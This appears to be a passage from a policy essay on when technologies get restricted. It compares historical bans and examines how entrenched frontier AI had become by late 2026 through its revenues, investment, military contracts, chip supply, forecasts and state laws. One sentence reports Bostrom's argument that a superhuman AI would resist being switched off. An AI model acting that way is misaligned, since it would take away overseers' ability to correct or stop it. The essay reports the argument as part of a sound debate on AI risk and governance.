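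Maas's list also includes technologies that people dropped or delayed for reasons other than restraint. People often drop a project because it costs too much or does not work, usually before anyone has used the result. Counting these projects as restraint credits early warnings with successes that no warning caused. Maas attributes the failure of nuclear-powered aircraft to both risk and cost. Other examples are delays in which nobody gave a warning, such as the flying shuttle, which weavers did without for some five thousand years until 1733. He also attributes the early decline of the electric car partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, although its short battery range seems a likelier cause. Maas accepts that motives are hard to establish, and that in some cases people seem to have stopped because they believed, rightly or wrongly, that a technology was unworkable, too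 expensive or redundant.

Maas and AI Impacts even classify the same project differently. Maas says that concern about risks and treaty commitments led the United States to hold back from Excalibur, a space-based missile defence system. AI Impacts, which had not investigated Excalibur, puts it on a separate list of technologies that people failed to pursue for reasons other than harm to others.

AI Impacts' definition handles this problem better, because it requires that someone gave up a large gain out of concern for others. The estimated gains in the three cases it investigated are enormous. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. But a technology can benefit the world without tempting any particular company. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have made Covid vaccines available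 more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives, yet the manufacturers might not have earned much more from selling them earlier. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

The three cases offer some evidence about timing. Geoengineering is at an early stage, and opposition from climate scientists and activists has kept even small experiments from going ahead. The scientists had influence because their community was small and a few prestigious people mattered a great deal in it. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on the subject in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo could hold back a field in which many people have already invested their careers.

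Nuclear power was already in use when opposition grew. At first, each doubling of capacity cut the cost of building a plant by a constant fraction. AI Impacts argues that from around 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaper and safer. If this is right, limiting a technology in the middle stage can interrupt the increasing returns that would otherwise entrench it, but opponents lose this opportunity if they wait until the technology is cheap.

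### A difference that timing did not cause

Even a complete record of warnings could mislead if early and late campaigns have different targets. Weapons that prove useless tend to disappear before they spread, so those still widely used after decades are mostly ones that armies value. Late campaigners therefore face harder targets on average. Statisticians call this confounding, where a third factor, here military value, is linked to both timing and success and creates a false connection between them.

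Suppose states agree to limit 60 per cent of low-value weapons and 10 per cent of high-value ones, whenever the campaign takes place.

| | Low-value weapons | High-value weapons | All weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early campaigns | 12 of 20 limited | 1 of 10 limited | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Late campaigns | 12 of 20 limited | 5 of 50 limited | 17 of 70 (24%) |

Early campaigns appear to succeed almost twice as often, even though timing did not change the outcome for any weapon. This false gap of 19 points is not much smaller than the 25-point gap between the early and late groups in Scharre and Lamberth's table.

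The usual remedy is to compare similar cases. In the invented example, a researcher who looked only at low-value weapons would find a success rate of 60 per cent at both stages and conclude correctly that timing did not matter. But this remedy can hide a real effect if delay itself makes weapons valuable. Suppose campaigners could challenge 40 weapons while all of them were still of low value, and would win 24 limits. If they wait until armies have come to depend on 20 of the weapons, they win only 2 limits on those and 12 on the other 20. That makes 14 in total, 10 fewer than if they had acted early. Yet a researcher who sorted the weapons by their value at the time of each campaign would again find success rates of 60 per cent for low-value weapons and 10 per cent for high-value ones, and would conclude that timing made no difference.

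Scholars therefore have to measure a weapon's value as it stood before the first campaign, without relying on knowledge of the outcome. If they judge it in hindsight, they are likely to decide that whatever states gave up was not worth much. Old budgets, orders and staff assessments might provide evidence of the earlier value.

Politics is another possible confounder. Vaynman argues that rivals are more likely to sign an arms control agreement when political upheaval in one country makes the others unsure how it will behave. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles followed the arrival of new leaders in Moscow. If she is right, when countries limit a weapon may depend on a change of government that had nothing to do with how far along the weapon was.

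### Comparisons that would tell us more

Collections of past cases could be improved by starting from warnings or proposals rather than from limits. The 1899 Hague conference is a small example, because its records include the proposals that failed. The great powers refused to limit the weapons they relied on and accepted three bans on newer ones, though they rejected a ban on submarines, which were also new. Being new seems to have made a weapon easier to ban, but only the ban on expanding bullets held. Early warnings may therefore help rules get adopted without making them more likely to last.

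*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, whether or not anyone managed to limit them. This avoids choosing cases by their outcome, but it would leave out a weapon that a warning stopped before any state adopted it. The method is therefore better suited to studying middle and late limits than early ones.

A researcher could also compare successive warnings about one technology, which removes many of the differences between weapons. The historical examples show no consistent pattern. The early ban on gas failed, but the one after the First World War largely held. The major powers accepted an early ban on bombing from the air, but several later refused to renew it. Proposals to ban submarines failed both before and after the war. Governments also changed their minds about the value of these weapons between attempts, so even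 these comparisons do not completely separate the effect of timing from the effect of value.

Forecasts from the time can help show whether a limit made any difference. When states agreed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades, but today nine do. The forecasters may have been too pessimistic, but they made their estimates without hindsight.

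The best comparison would be a single warning that reached many countries at once, when the technology was at a different stage in each. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 came close. Italy, which had only a few reactors, turned against nuclear power in a referendum the next year, while France, which depended heavily on nuclear power, kept its plants. If the same pattern held across many countries, it would be good evidence that entrenchment prevents countries from limiting a technology. But the countries with few reactors may have distrusted nuclear power even before the accident. Germany also fits the theory poorly, because it decided to close its reactors in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, even though it had relied on them for decades.

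## How entrenched frontier AI is in December 2026

Today's frontier models have reached the late stage by the definition used for past technologies, because hundreds of millions of people use them and ChatGPT, the first popular chatbot, came out four years ago. The AI that the gravest warnings are about is still at the early stage, because nobody has yet built AI that can take over AI research or surpass experts at nearly everything. The companies that sell today's models are also trying to build this more capable AI, so the industry that has grown up around today's models will influence any attempt to limit it.

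### Revenue, shares and spending

The two largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have grown about as fast as any companies of their size ever have. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Anthropic reportedly accounted for $65 billion of the August total, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025.

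OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion in October, about $20 billion lower than earlier reports, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills 2026). The earlier figure counted sales through partners in full. Anthropic's figure also counts them this way, so its lead over OpenAI is smaller than it looks.

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became the first major AI developer to sell shares to the public. It raised $81 billion, more than any company before it, and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A limit that hurts Anthropic now also hurts its outside shareholders and its employees, many of whom can become millionaires by selling their stock. If the company joins the main American share index, funds that track the index will have to buy its shares, and ordinary savers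 will own part of it too. Anthropic's unusual structure may slightly weaken the pressure to oppose such limits, because a trust can elect most of the board and the company says it will balance shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity.

The industry's spending is much larger than its revenue. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* that Anthropic is unprofitable under standard accounting rules and has signed deals to spend $900 billion on computing, $70 billion of it within twelve months. At Anthropic's July rate of sales, that $70 billion would take all of its revenue for the year.

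Totals for the whole industry overlap, so they should not be added together.

| What it measures | Amount | Who and what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Money already spent | Over $1 trillion by July 2026 | Large technology companies' AI infrastructure |
| Future commitments | Over $3 trillion in October 2026 | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle: leases, buildings, equipment and energy |
| Total exposure | Just over $4 trillion in November 2026 | The same five and SpaceX: existing debt, leases, orders and guarantees |
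| Bonds issued in 2026 | Over $305 billion | The largest cloud companies |

The first figure comes from Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, and the second from Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. The other two are Bank of England estimates reported by Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, and by Morningstar (2026), in *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*.

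The commitments are growing quickly, and Alphabet's alone exceed $1 trillion, nearly eight times the total a year earlier. The $3 trillion includes some items unrelated to data centres, such as Amazon's content deals. Even so, because of the spending, Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in history, now pay out more cash than they bring in.

Most of this money is promised rather than spent. Nobody can recover the first trillion dollars, but about $1.3 trillion of the commitments are for leases that have not started, some of which run for thirty years. A company could try to cancel or renegotiate those leases, although it would probably pay a penalty. A limit in 2026 would therefore waste less money than the same limit in 2029, when the buildings are finished and full of chips.

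Borrowing spreads the potential losses beyond the technology companies. The largest cloud companies will issue more than twice as many AI-related bonds in 2026 as in 2025, and these bonds will make up about 8 per cent of all borrowing by financially sound companies. Together with chip makers and data centre operators, the cloud companies are borrowing more than the British government. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others.

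The same report warns that AI agents are hard to control and are making cyber risks a bigger threat to financial stability. But AI's financial links give governments a reason to hesitate over a strict limit. When Congress considered restricting CFCs, it had to think about refrigerator makers and a few chemical companies. A sudden halt to AI development could hurt lenders, as well as pension savers who don't use AI themselves, and the Bank says AI investment has been supporting global growth.

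This building programme clearly shows two of Collingridge's four signs of an inflexible technology, because it is extremely capital-intensive and its largest data centres are enormous. The other two signs, long lead times and specialised infrastructure, are weaker. Developers can build a data centre in a year or two, much faster than a nuclear power station. The infrastructure is also less specialised than it seems, because the same chips can run an old model, train a new one or do some kinds of scientific computing.

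### Money in politics

People in the AI industry have begun to spend heavily on American elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state-by-state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. ABC News reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX has an AI business, spent nearly $500 million on the 2026 midterm elections and later said he regretted it. Musk has many political interests besides AI, so at most part of that sum was spent to defend the industry.

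The AI industry is rich and organised, but it is divided over regulation. Parson's argument about organised interests would lead us to expect a united industry facing a scattered public. The elections also did not go entirely the industry's way. Ortutay reports that newly elected Democrats in Congress have promised to crack down on AI companies. Texas and Georgia, which had offered incentives for data centres, elected governors who have promised to stop new construction.

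Those governors were responding to a backlash against data centres, which are a visible local nuisance. The backlash resembles the complaints about dust from cars in 1908 more than it resembles AI researchers' warnings. But a limit on data centres would also restrict the computing power available for more capable models, whatever voters' reasons for supporting the limit.

### Users and the firms that depend on AI

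About 17.8 per cent of the world's working-age population, or more than 900 million people, uses AI, according to a Microsoft estimate cited in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026). Torreggiani and colleagues argue that organisations are adopting AI faster than they can control it because they fear falling behind competitors. This is a form of increasing returns, since each company that adopts AI gives its rivals another reason to do the same, whether or not the technology has improved.

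Businesses also increasingly depend on the same few suppliers. The Bank of England says AI is tying financial firms together through "common technologies and providers", so that one failure could disrupt many of them. A rule that suddenly withdrew a leading model would have a similar effect.

However, most users depend on AI in general more than on any particular model. A typist who had learned QWERTY needed weeks of practice to change keyboards, but someone who gives a chatbot instructions in plain English can give the same instructions to another one right away. Companies that have built software around a single model would find switching harder, but they already switch models when a new version comes out.

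It is therefore very important whether a limit applies to current models or future ones. Taking away current models would affect hundreds of millions of people at once. Stopping developers from training more powerful ones would deprive those people only of improvements they had been expecting.

### Military customers

In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. For Anthropic, the maximum payment would be about 0.3 per cent of annual revenue at the July 2026 rate. The developers could easily survive without these contracts, so military use entrenches AI mainly by giving the government a reason to protect it.

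Defence contractors have also formed partnerships with AI companies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes systems that assign tasks to drones and propose sequences of steps for finding and attacking a target. The Pentagon is working on a network that would connect sensors and commanders across all its forces and use AI to interpret the information. It plans to link this network with the command system for nuclear weapons.

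A dispute in February 2026 showed how far this dependence had gone. Anthropic had told the Pentagon it could not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using the models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a risk to the military supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. In March, a federal judge temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic.

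Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's models, which suggests that it was already using them for work it could not stop immediately. But it could consider replacing them only because other companies offered similar models. The military needed frontier AI but did not depend on any one developer, so a developer acting alone could do little to limit the military's use of it. Anthropic had the same problem with its promise to pause, which it had dropped that same week because competitors might not stop.

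The Pentagon is building permanent organisations around autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that it plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes, and that an internal memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to start work. A command has officers, a budget and a place in war plans, all of which made established weapons hard to give up. However, many of the drones it will run do not use frontier models, so the command is better evidence of the military's commitment to autonomy than of its need for any new chatbot.

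China's armed forces are interested in the same technology. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama, which the American company Meta had released for anyone to download, into a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. The tool was described in a research paper, which is weak evidence that soldiers use it. But each government can cite the other's projects to argue against proposed limits, and neither can easily tell how far the other has got.

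Military use of frontier AI is probably at the middle stage. Fujimoto and Benz note that US government auditors recommended in 2025 that the Pentagon find a way to guide investment in its command network and measure progress. Auditors would be unlikely to recommend this for a system that commanders already relied on every day. Fujimoto and Benz also think that countries are still working out what they want from military AI, and that it may be too soon for formal arms control. They suggest starting with measures that make each side's plans easier for the other to understand. Renic's argument about viability is a reason not to wait, because once governments know what the technology is worth to them, they may no longer want to limit it.

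### Chips and other points of control

A technology can be very costly to stop and still be easy to control if everyone who makes it relies on a few suppliers. DuPont produced nearly a quarter of the world's CFCs, so its decision to stop affected thousands of factories that used them. The cost of stopping a technology determines whether governments want a limit, but their ability to enforce one depends partly on how many suppliers there are.

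Frontier AI depends on one of the world's most concentrated supply chains. Nvidia designs most of the chips, but Google and Amazon also design their own. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. It needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make to print the finest circuits. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply almost all of the high-speed memory.

Governments have already used this concentration. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, although it has changed the rules several times. The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines there. These are binding limits on mature and very profitable products. Their purpose is to hold back a rival rather than to make AI safer, but they show that a few governments can decide who gets the chips.

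Chips also wear out or become outdated much faster than most infrastructure. Technology companies usually spread the cost of their AI servers over five or six years, while a nuclear reactor may run for sixty. Suppose a developer replaces a fifth of its chips every year. If its suppliers stopped selling to it, it would lose 20 per cent of its computing power in a year and 60 per cent in three, without anyone having to switch off a machine. In practice the developer would run its old chips for longer, so the decline would be slower. But the industry has to keep buying chips just to maintain its computing power, and each purchase is an opportunity to attach conditions.

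Fujimoto and Benz are less hopeful about control. They repeat Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's argument that nuclear weapons need large physical plants, whereas AI is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. This argument fits research ideas better than frontier models, which require computing power on a much larger scale. One company has committed $900 billion to it.

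They have a stronger case that it is hard to check what the chips are used for. Inspectors enforcing the 1987 missile treaty could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked identical. No instrument can do the same for an AI model. Researchers are trying to work out how models function internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, just as Britain expected to detect a new battleship, a rival could probably use satellites to detect a huge new data centre, but could not see what was running inside.

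Control over chips also does little about models that already exist. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can keep a copy, and nobody can recall it. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer chips, so a cap on computing power that stops a dangerous model one year may not stop it a few years later. China has responded to the American restrictions by developing its own chips. Controlling the chip supply therefore works best for the largest new models, and for a limited time.

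### Wide use, shallow use

Counting users can exaggerate how much people depend on a technology, since it includes people who ask a chatbot for a recipe once a month. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but their use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

They compare AI with electricity, which took about forty years after the first central power station to raise productivity noticeably. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they also redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work, which brought large gains. If AI follows the same path, most of the economy has not yet made the changes that would be hardest to reverse.

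The survey is more than two years old, and use has deepened since then, especially among programmers. You and Bye's revenue figures also suggest that AI is spreading faster than an ordinary technology, because businesses do not increase their spending severalfold in a year on something they hardly use. But much of that money comes from software and a few other kinds of office work. Hospitals, schools and factories could give up frontier AI in 2026 far more easily than they could give up electricity or the internet.

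### The AI that nobody has built

For warnings about the most powerful AI, the line between early and late is a capability rather than a product. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes two future systems. The first is a superhuman AI researcher. A company has one when it would rather keep the AI and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The second is an AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could therefore automate all white-collar work.

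Neither exists, so both are at the early stage, with no customers relying on them and no army trained with them. A limit on building them would resemble the 1967 treaty that kept nuclear weapons out of orbit, because it would ban a technology before it was entrenched, even though the industry behind it already was.

The atomic bomb in the summer of 1945 is a less comforting comparison, because the Franck Report came before anyone had used the bomb but after the government had spent most of the money. AI companies have also spent heavily before reaching their goal, although they have promised to spend far more than they have so far. A data centre built for a future automated researcher can earn money by running today's models, whereas the plants built for the bomb had hardly any other use.

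It is also hard to say where the early stage ends, because AI is taking over research gradually, whereas a mirror bacterium either exists or does not. Developers already use their models to write code and run experiments, and a company might use a superhuman AI researcher internally for months before telling anyone. A rule that applied only when a product went on sale would come too late, because the AI would already have been helping to build its successor.

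### How long the early stage may last

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) noted in *AI 2027* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most things people can, would arrive within five years. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

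The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher sooner than that. In its November 2026 update, all the forecasters think one will probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development by a substantial amount. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI that can surpass top experts at virtually everything arriving before 2028. Three months earlier, even the forecaster who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

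| Who | What they expect | When | Time left from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A superhuman AI researcher, more likely than not | During 2027 | Up to 13 months |
| AI Futures Project | AI that surpasses top experts, 35–65% likely | Before 2028 | Up to 13 months |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher, as a goal | By March 2028 | About 15 months |
| Heads of three developers, as of April 2025 | AGI | Within five years | Up to 40 months |

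The AI Futures Project made its change mainly because of an estimate by METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR thought that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Under their own model, the chance of this happening by November 2026 had been less than 4 per cent.

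If overall progress is 1.7 times as fast, AI must have made researchers considerably more than 1.7 times as productive. Research also depends on computing power for experiments, so faster staff soon have to wait for results.

Lifland and colleagues then projected the trend in several ways. One method draws a straight line through recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, and gives a date of July or September 2027 for a superhuman researcher. Another extends what developers' staff report about how much AI speeds up their work, and gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. Its date is earlier than the straight-line method's because it usually assumes that AI already had better research taste in September 2026, and because it allows for further automation of research.

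These methods agree quite closely, but they rely on much of the same evidence. The most important piece is a rough estimate about a single company, and people may overstate how much a tool helps them. The authors also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change their main conclusions.

The AI Futures Project has predicted both faster and slower progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable targets was about 65 per cent as fast as they had predicted, and later raised the figure to 75 per cent. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his middle estimate for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. By November the group thought that the speed-up from AI was five months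 ahead of its original scenario. Someone planning a limit should take seriously the possibility that the early stage ends in 2027, and also allow for it to last several years longer.

Even the longer estimates leave little time compared with how long earlier limits took. The American rule on mirror life came nineteen months after the warning, and the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA took nearly two years. The ban on CFC aerosols took about four years, and the protocol on blinding lasers took nine. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives by the end of 2027, a government starting in December 2026 would have to act faster than governments did in any of these cases. Only the voluntary pause on recombinant DNA took effect quickly enough, and the scientists behind it had almost no industry to contend with.

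### Does the investment depend on the next stage?

If investors will lose their money unless someone builds AI that surpasses experts, limiting that AI is already almost as hard as limiting today's models. If selling more of today's AI can repay them, a limit is still easier to impose before the more capable AI is built.

The median AI company's shares cost 31 times the profit investors expected over the following year, compared with 19 times for the wider market, according to the Bank of England's *All chips in!* To justify a share price that values it at $1.75 trillion, Anthropic would need a yearly profit of roughly $56 billion at the AI companies' ratio, or $92 billion at the wider market's. With a 30 per cent profit margin, it would need yearly revenue of between $190 billion and $310 billion, roughly three to five times its annualised revenue in July 2026.

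That is a lot for a company that loses money, and the 30 per cent is only an assumption. But Anthropic and OpenAI together grew 3.5 times in the first eight months of 2026. If more businesses adopted models only somewhat better than today's, Anthropic could plausibly earn enough without building an AI that surpasses experts at everything.

OpenAI's recent trouble suggests that a developer needs to keep improving its models. Its annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, 20 per cent below what it had hoped for. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that insiders blamed a disappointing new model and customers who were not spending more. Two flat months at one company are weak evidence, and some of those customers may have gone to Anthropic. Investors do react strongly to such news, though. *AI stocks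 crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that AI companies' shares fell in October on the news that OpenAI's revenue was lower than people had believed.

A company that stopped improving its models while its rivals continued would lose customers to them. If every developer had to stop at the same point, none would lose customers this way, although free models would gradually catch up and push prices down. Each developer's investment therefore depends on its own next model much more than the industry's depends on a superhuman AI researcher. DuPont was in a similar position after the American aerosol ban cost it sales that European producers kept, and it later supported an international limit on CFCs.

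The Bank of England's paper says companies are building data centres both to make AI more capable and to serve the growing number of people they expect to use it. It cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI data centres will need $5.2 trillion of investment by 2030, both for training new models and for running them. If governments stopped the training of more powerful models, companies could use the spare chips to serve customers more cheaply. Some of the leases would turn out to be mistakes, but the research firm Gartner has warned that much of the spending may never pay off anyway.

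Lenders are in a weaker position than shareholders because they cannot wait decades for AI to spread through the economy as electricity did. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) expected companies to raise about half of the money for AI infrastructure from outside. Companies must pay interest and rent even if they don't find enough customers. A developer that has committed to pay more than its current models can earn will have a strong reason to build the next one quickly, and further borrowing will increase that pressure.

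## What warnings about AI have produced

Since 1960, people have warned about roughly the same danger from AI, machines that outpace the people in charge of them. They gave these warnings before there were AI products to sell, while use was spreading, and after AI had gained hundreds of millions of users. Comparing what the warnings produced at each stage keeps the technology roughly constant, although the AI of 2026 has little in common with the AI of 1960.

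### Before there was an industry

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, wrote in *Science* in 1960 that machines might act too fast for people to step in before the damage was done. People had therefore "better be quite sure" that the purpose they gave a machine was the one they really wanted. Five years later the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at every intellectual task would design a better machine, which would design a better one still. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

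Good began the same paper by saying that human survival depended on building this machine early. In notes from 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction".

No government limited anything in response, and it is hard to see what one could have limited. Collingridge's problem of knowledge was severe in 1965. Nobody knew which kind of program might lead to Good's machine, so a rule strict enough to stop it would have had to cover computers in general.

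Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, co-founded an institute in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI sooner. Within a few years he decided that such an AI could destroy humanity unless its makers designed it with great care, and he turned the institute to that problem. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off, and that people might get only one attempt at making it safe.

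Early warnings about AI, from Wiener to Bostrom, produced no limits on the technology in 54 years, but hardly any of these writers asked for limits. Yudkowsky and Bostrom mostly wanted research on how to control a superhuman AI, and they got some. Elon Musk gave $10 million for it in January 2015. The early record on AI is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about whether governments ignore early requests for limits.

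### From warning to laboratory

Some readers of these warnings went on to build the technology. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010, said in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran, and Thiel put money into the company. So did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whom Yudkowsky's writing had convinced of the danger.

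The link is easier to follow at OpenAI because Sam Altman's statements can be dated. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's book. In March he called on governments to regulate it. In May he emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He and Musk announced OpenAI that December. Altman had moved from seeking restraint to seeking speed in about two months, compared with six for Szilard. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and "was critical in the decision to start openai".

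Anthropic came from the same line of thought. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had worked on AI safety research since 2016 and left OpenAI with several colleagues to start the company in 2021. Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he expected a careful developer to draw the rest of the industry into a "race to the top" on safety. He admits that this approach works best for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

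Most of this evidence comes from the founders, who have reason to claim a noble motive rather than ambition or money. The email is better evidence than the later recollections, because Altman wrote it privately and it became public only through a lawsuit. But it shows rivalry with Google as clearly as fear of AI.

The warnings also had a limited effect on when these systems arrived. Google, Facebook and the Chinese company Baidu were already competing for AI researchers after 2012, when a neural network won an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2017 Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, without being led to it by any warning. But OpenAI committed earlier and more heavily than Google to making such models very large, and ChatGPT set off the present race. Without the warnings, somebody would still have built systems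 like these, quite possibly a few years later. This claim is weaker than Altman's, but it still means that warnings of catastrophe helped to shorten the early stage.

However, the AI industry, whose founders had read Bostrom, has conceded more about its own dangers than Ethyl or the early car makers did.

### A pause that nobody took

In March 2023 ChatGPT was four months old and spreading quickly, but few businesses relied on it. That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it.

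No major laboratory paused. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, in July.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a slowdown in 2023 "made little sense". He argues that researchers would have had nothing to study, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He also had a commercial interest in the question, since Anthropic would have been a much smaller company if everyone had stopped. His argument is reasonable for laboratory research, but the letter's signers also wanted time to build regulators, auditors and law, which did not require a dangerous model. Those institutions were still missing in 2026, when Amodei himself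 asked for them.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no specific limits on AI, which is probably why so many of them could sign it. Governments responded within months. Britain held an international summit and set up an institute to test models, and President Joe Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government. Early rules do not always last, however, and President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

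### Europe's law and California's veto

The European Union's AI Act goes further than any of the American laws. The European Commission's 2021 proposal focused on practices such as social scoring and uses such as hiring, and legislators added most of the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those rules with voluntary codes. France and Germany each had a promising young AI company to protect. The rules survived in a milder form.

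Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required developers of the largest models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but the Act doesn't cap capability or require a licence to train a model.

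In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing a different part of the Act, the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The proposal would delay some of these rules from August 2026 to December 2027 and others to August 2028. The technical standards were late, and companies had complained about the burden. These rules affect thousands of firms across the economy, while only a handful of developers train the largest models. In this case, the pressure for delay came where the technology was most widely used, as Collingridge would have expected.

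California came close to a real restriction on AI development. A bill called SB 1047 would have required developers spending more than $100 million on training a model to have a way to shut it down completely before training began. It would also have barred them from releasing the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024 over the objections of OpenAI, Google and Meta, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

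Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, even though a small model used in a sensitive setting might be more dangerous, and he wanted rules based on evidence of how the technology was developing. Both objections were about knowledge, but companies had also used their power to lobby against the bill, and nobody outside the governor's office can say which influenced him more.

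### Laws that ask for paperwork

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a bill by the same state senator. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Developers that meet these requirements can train and release any model they like. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version New York's legislators had passed that June would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a text much closer to California's, without that clause.

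Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it that month as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. The law goes beyond disclosure requirements because an auditor can embarrass a company that breaks its own safety rules, but it does not stop the company from building anything.

| Measure | Date | Does it restrict development or release? | Does it require disclosure? |
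|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the largest models | In effect from August 2025 | Partly: developers must reduce serious risks, and the Commission can withdraw a model | Yes |
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed September 2024 | It would have | It would have |
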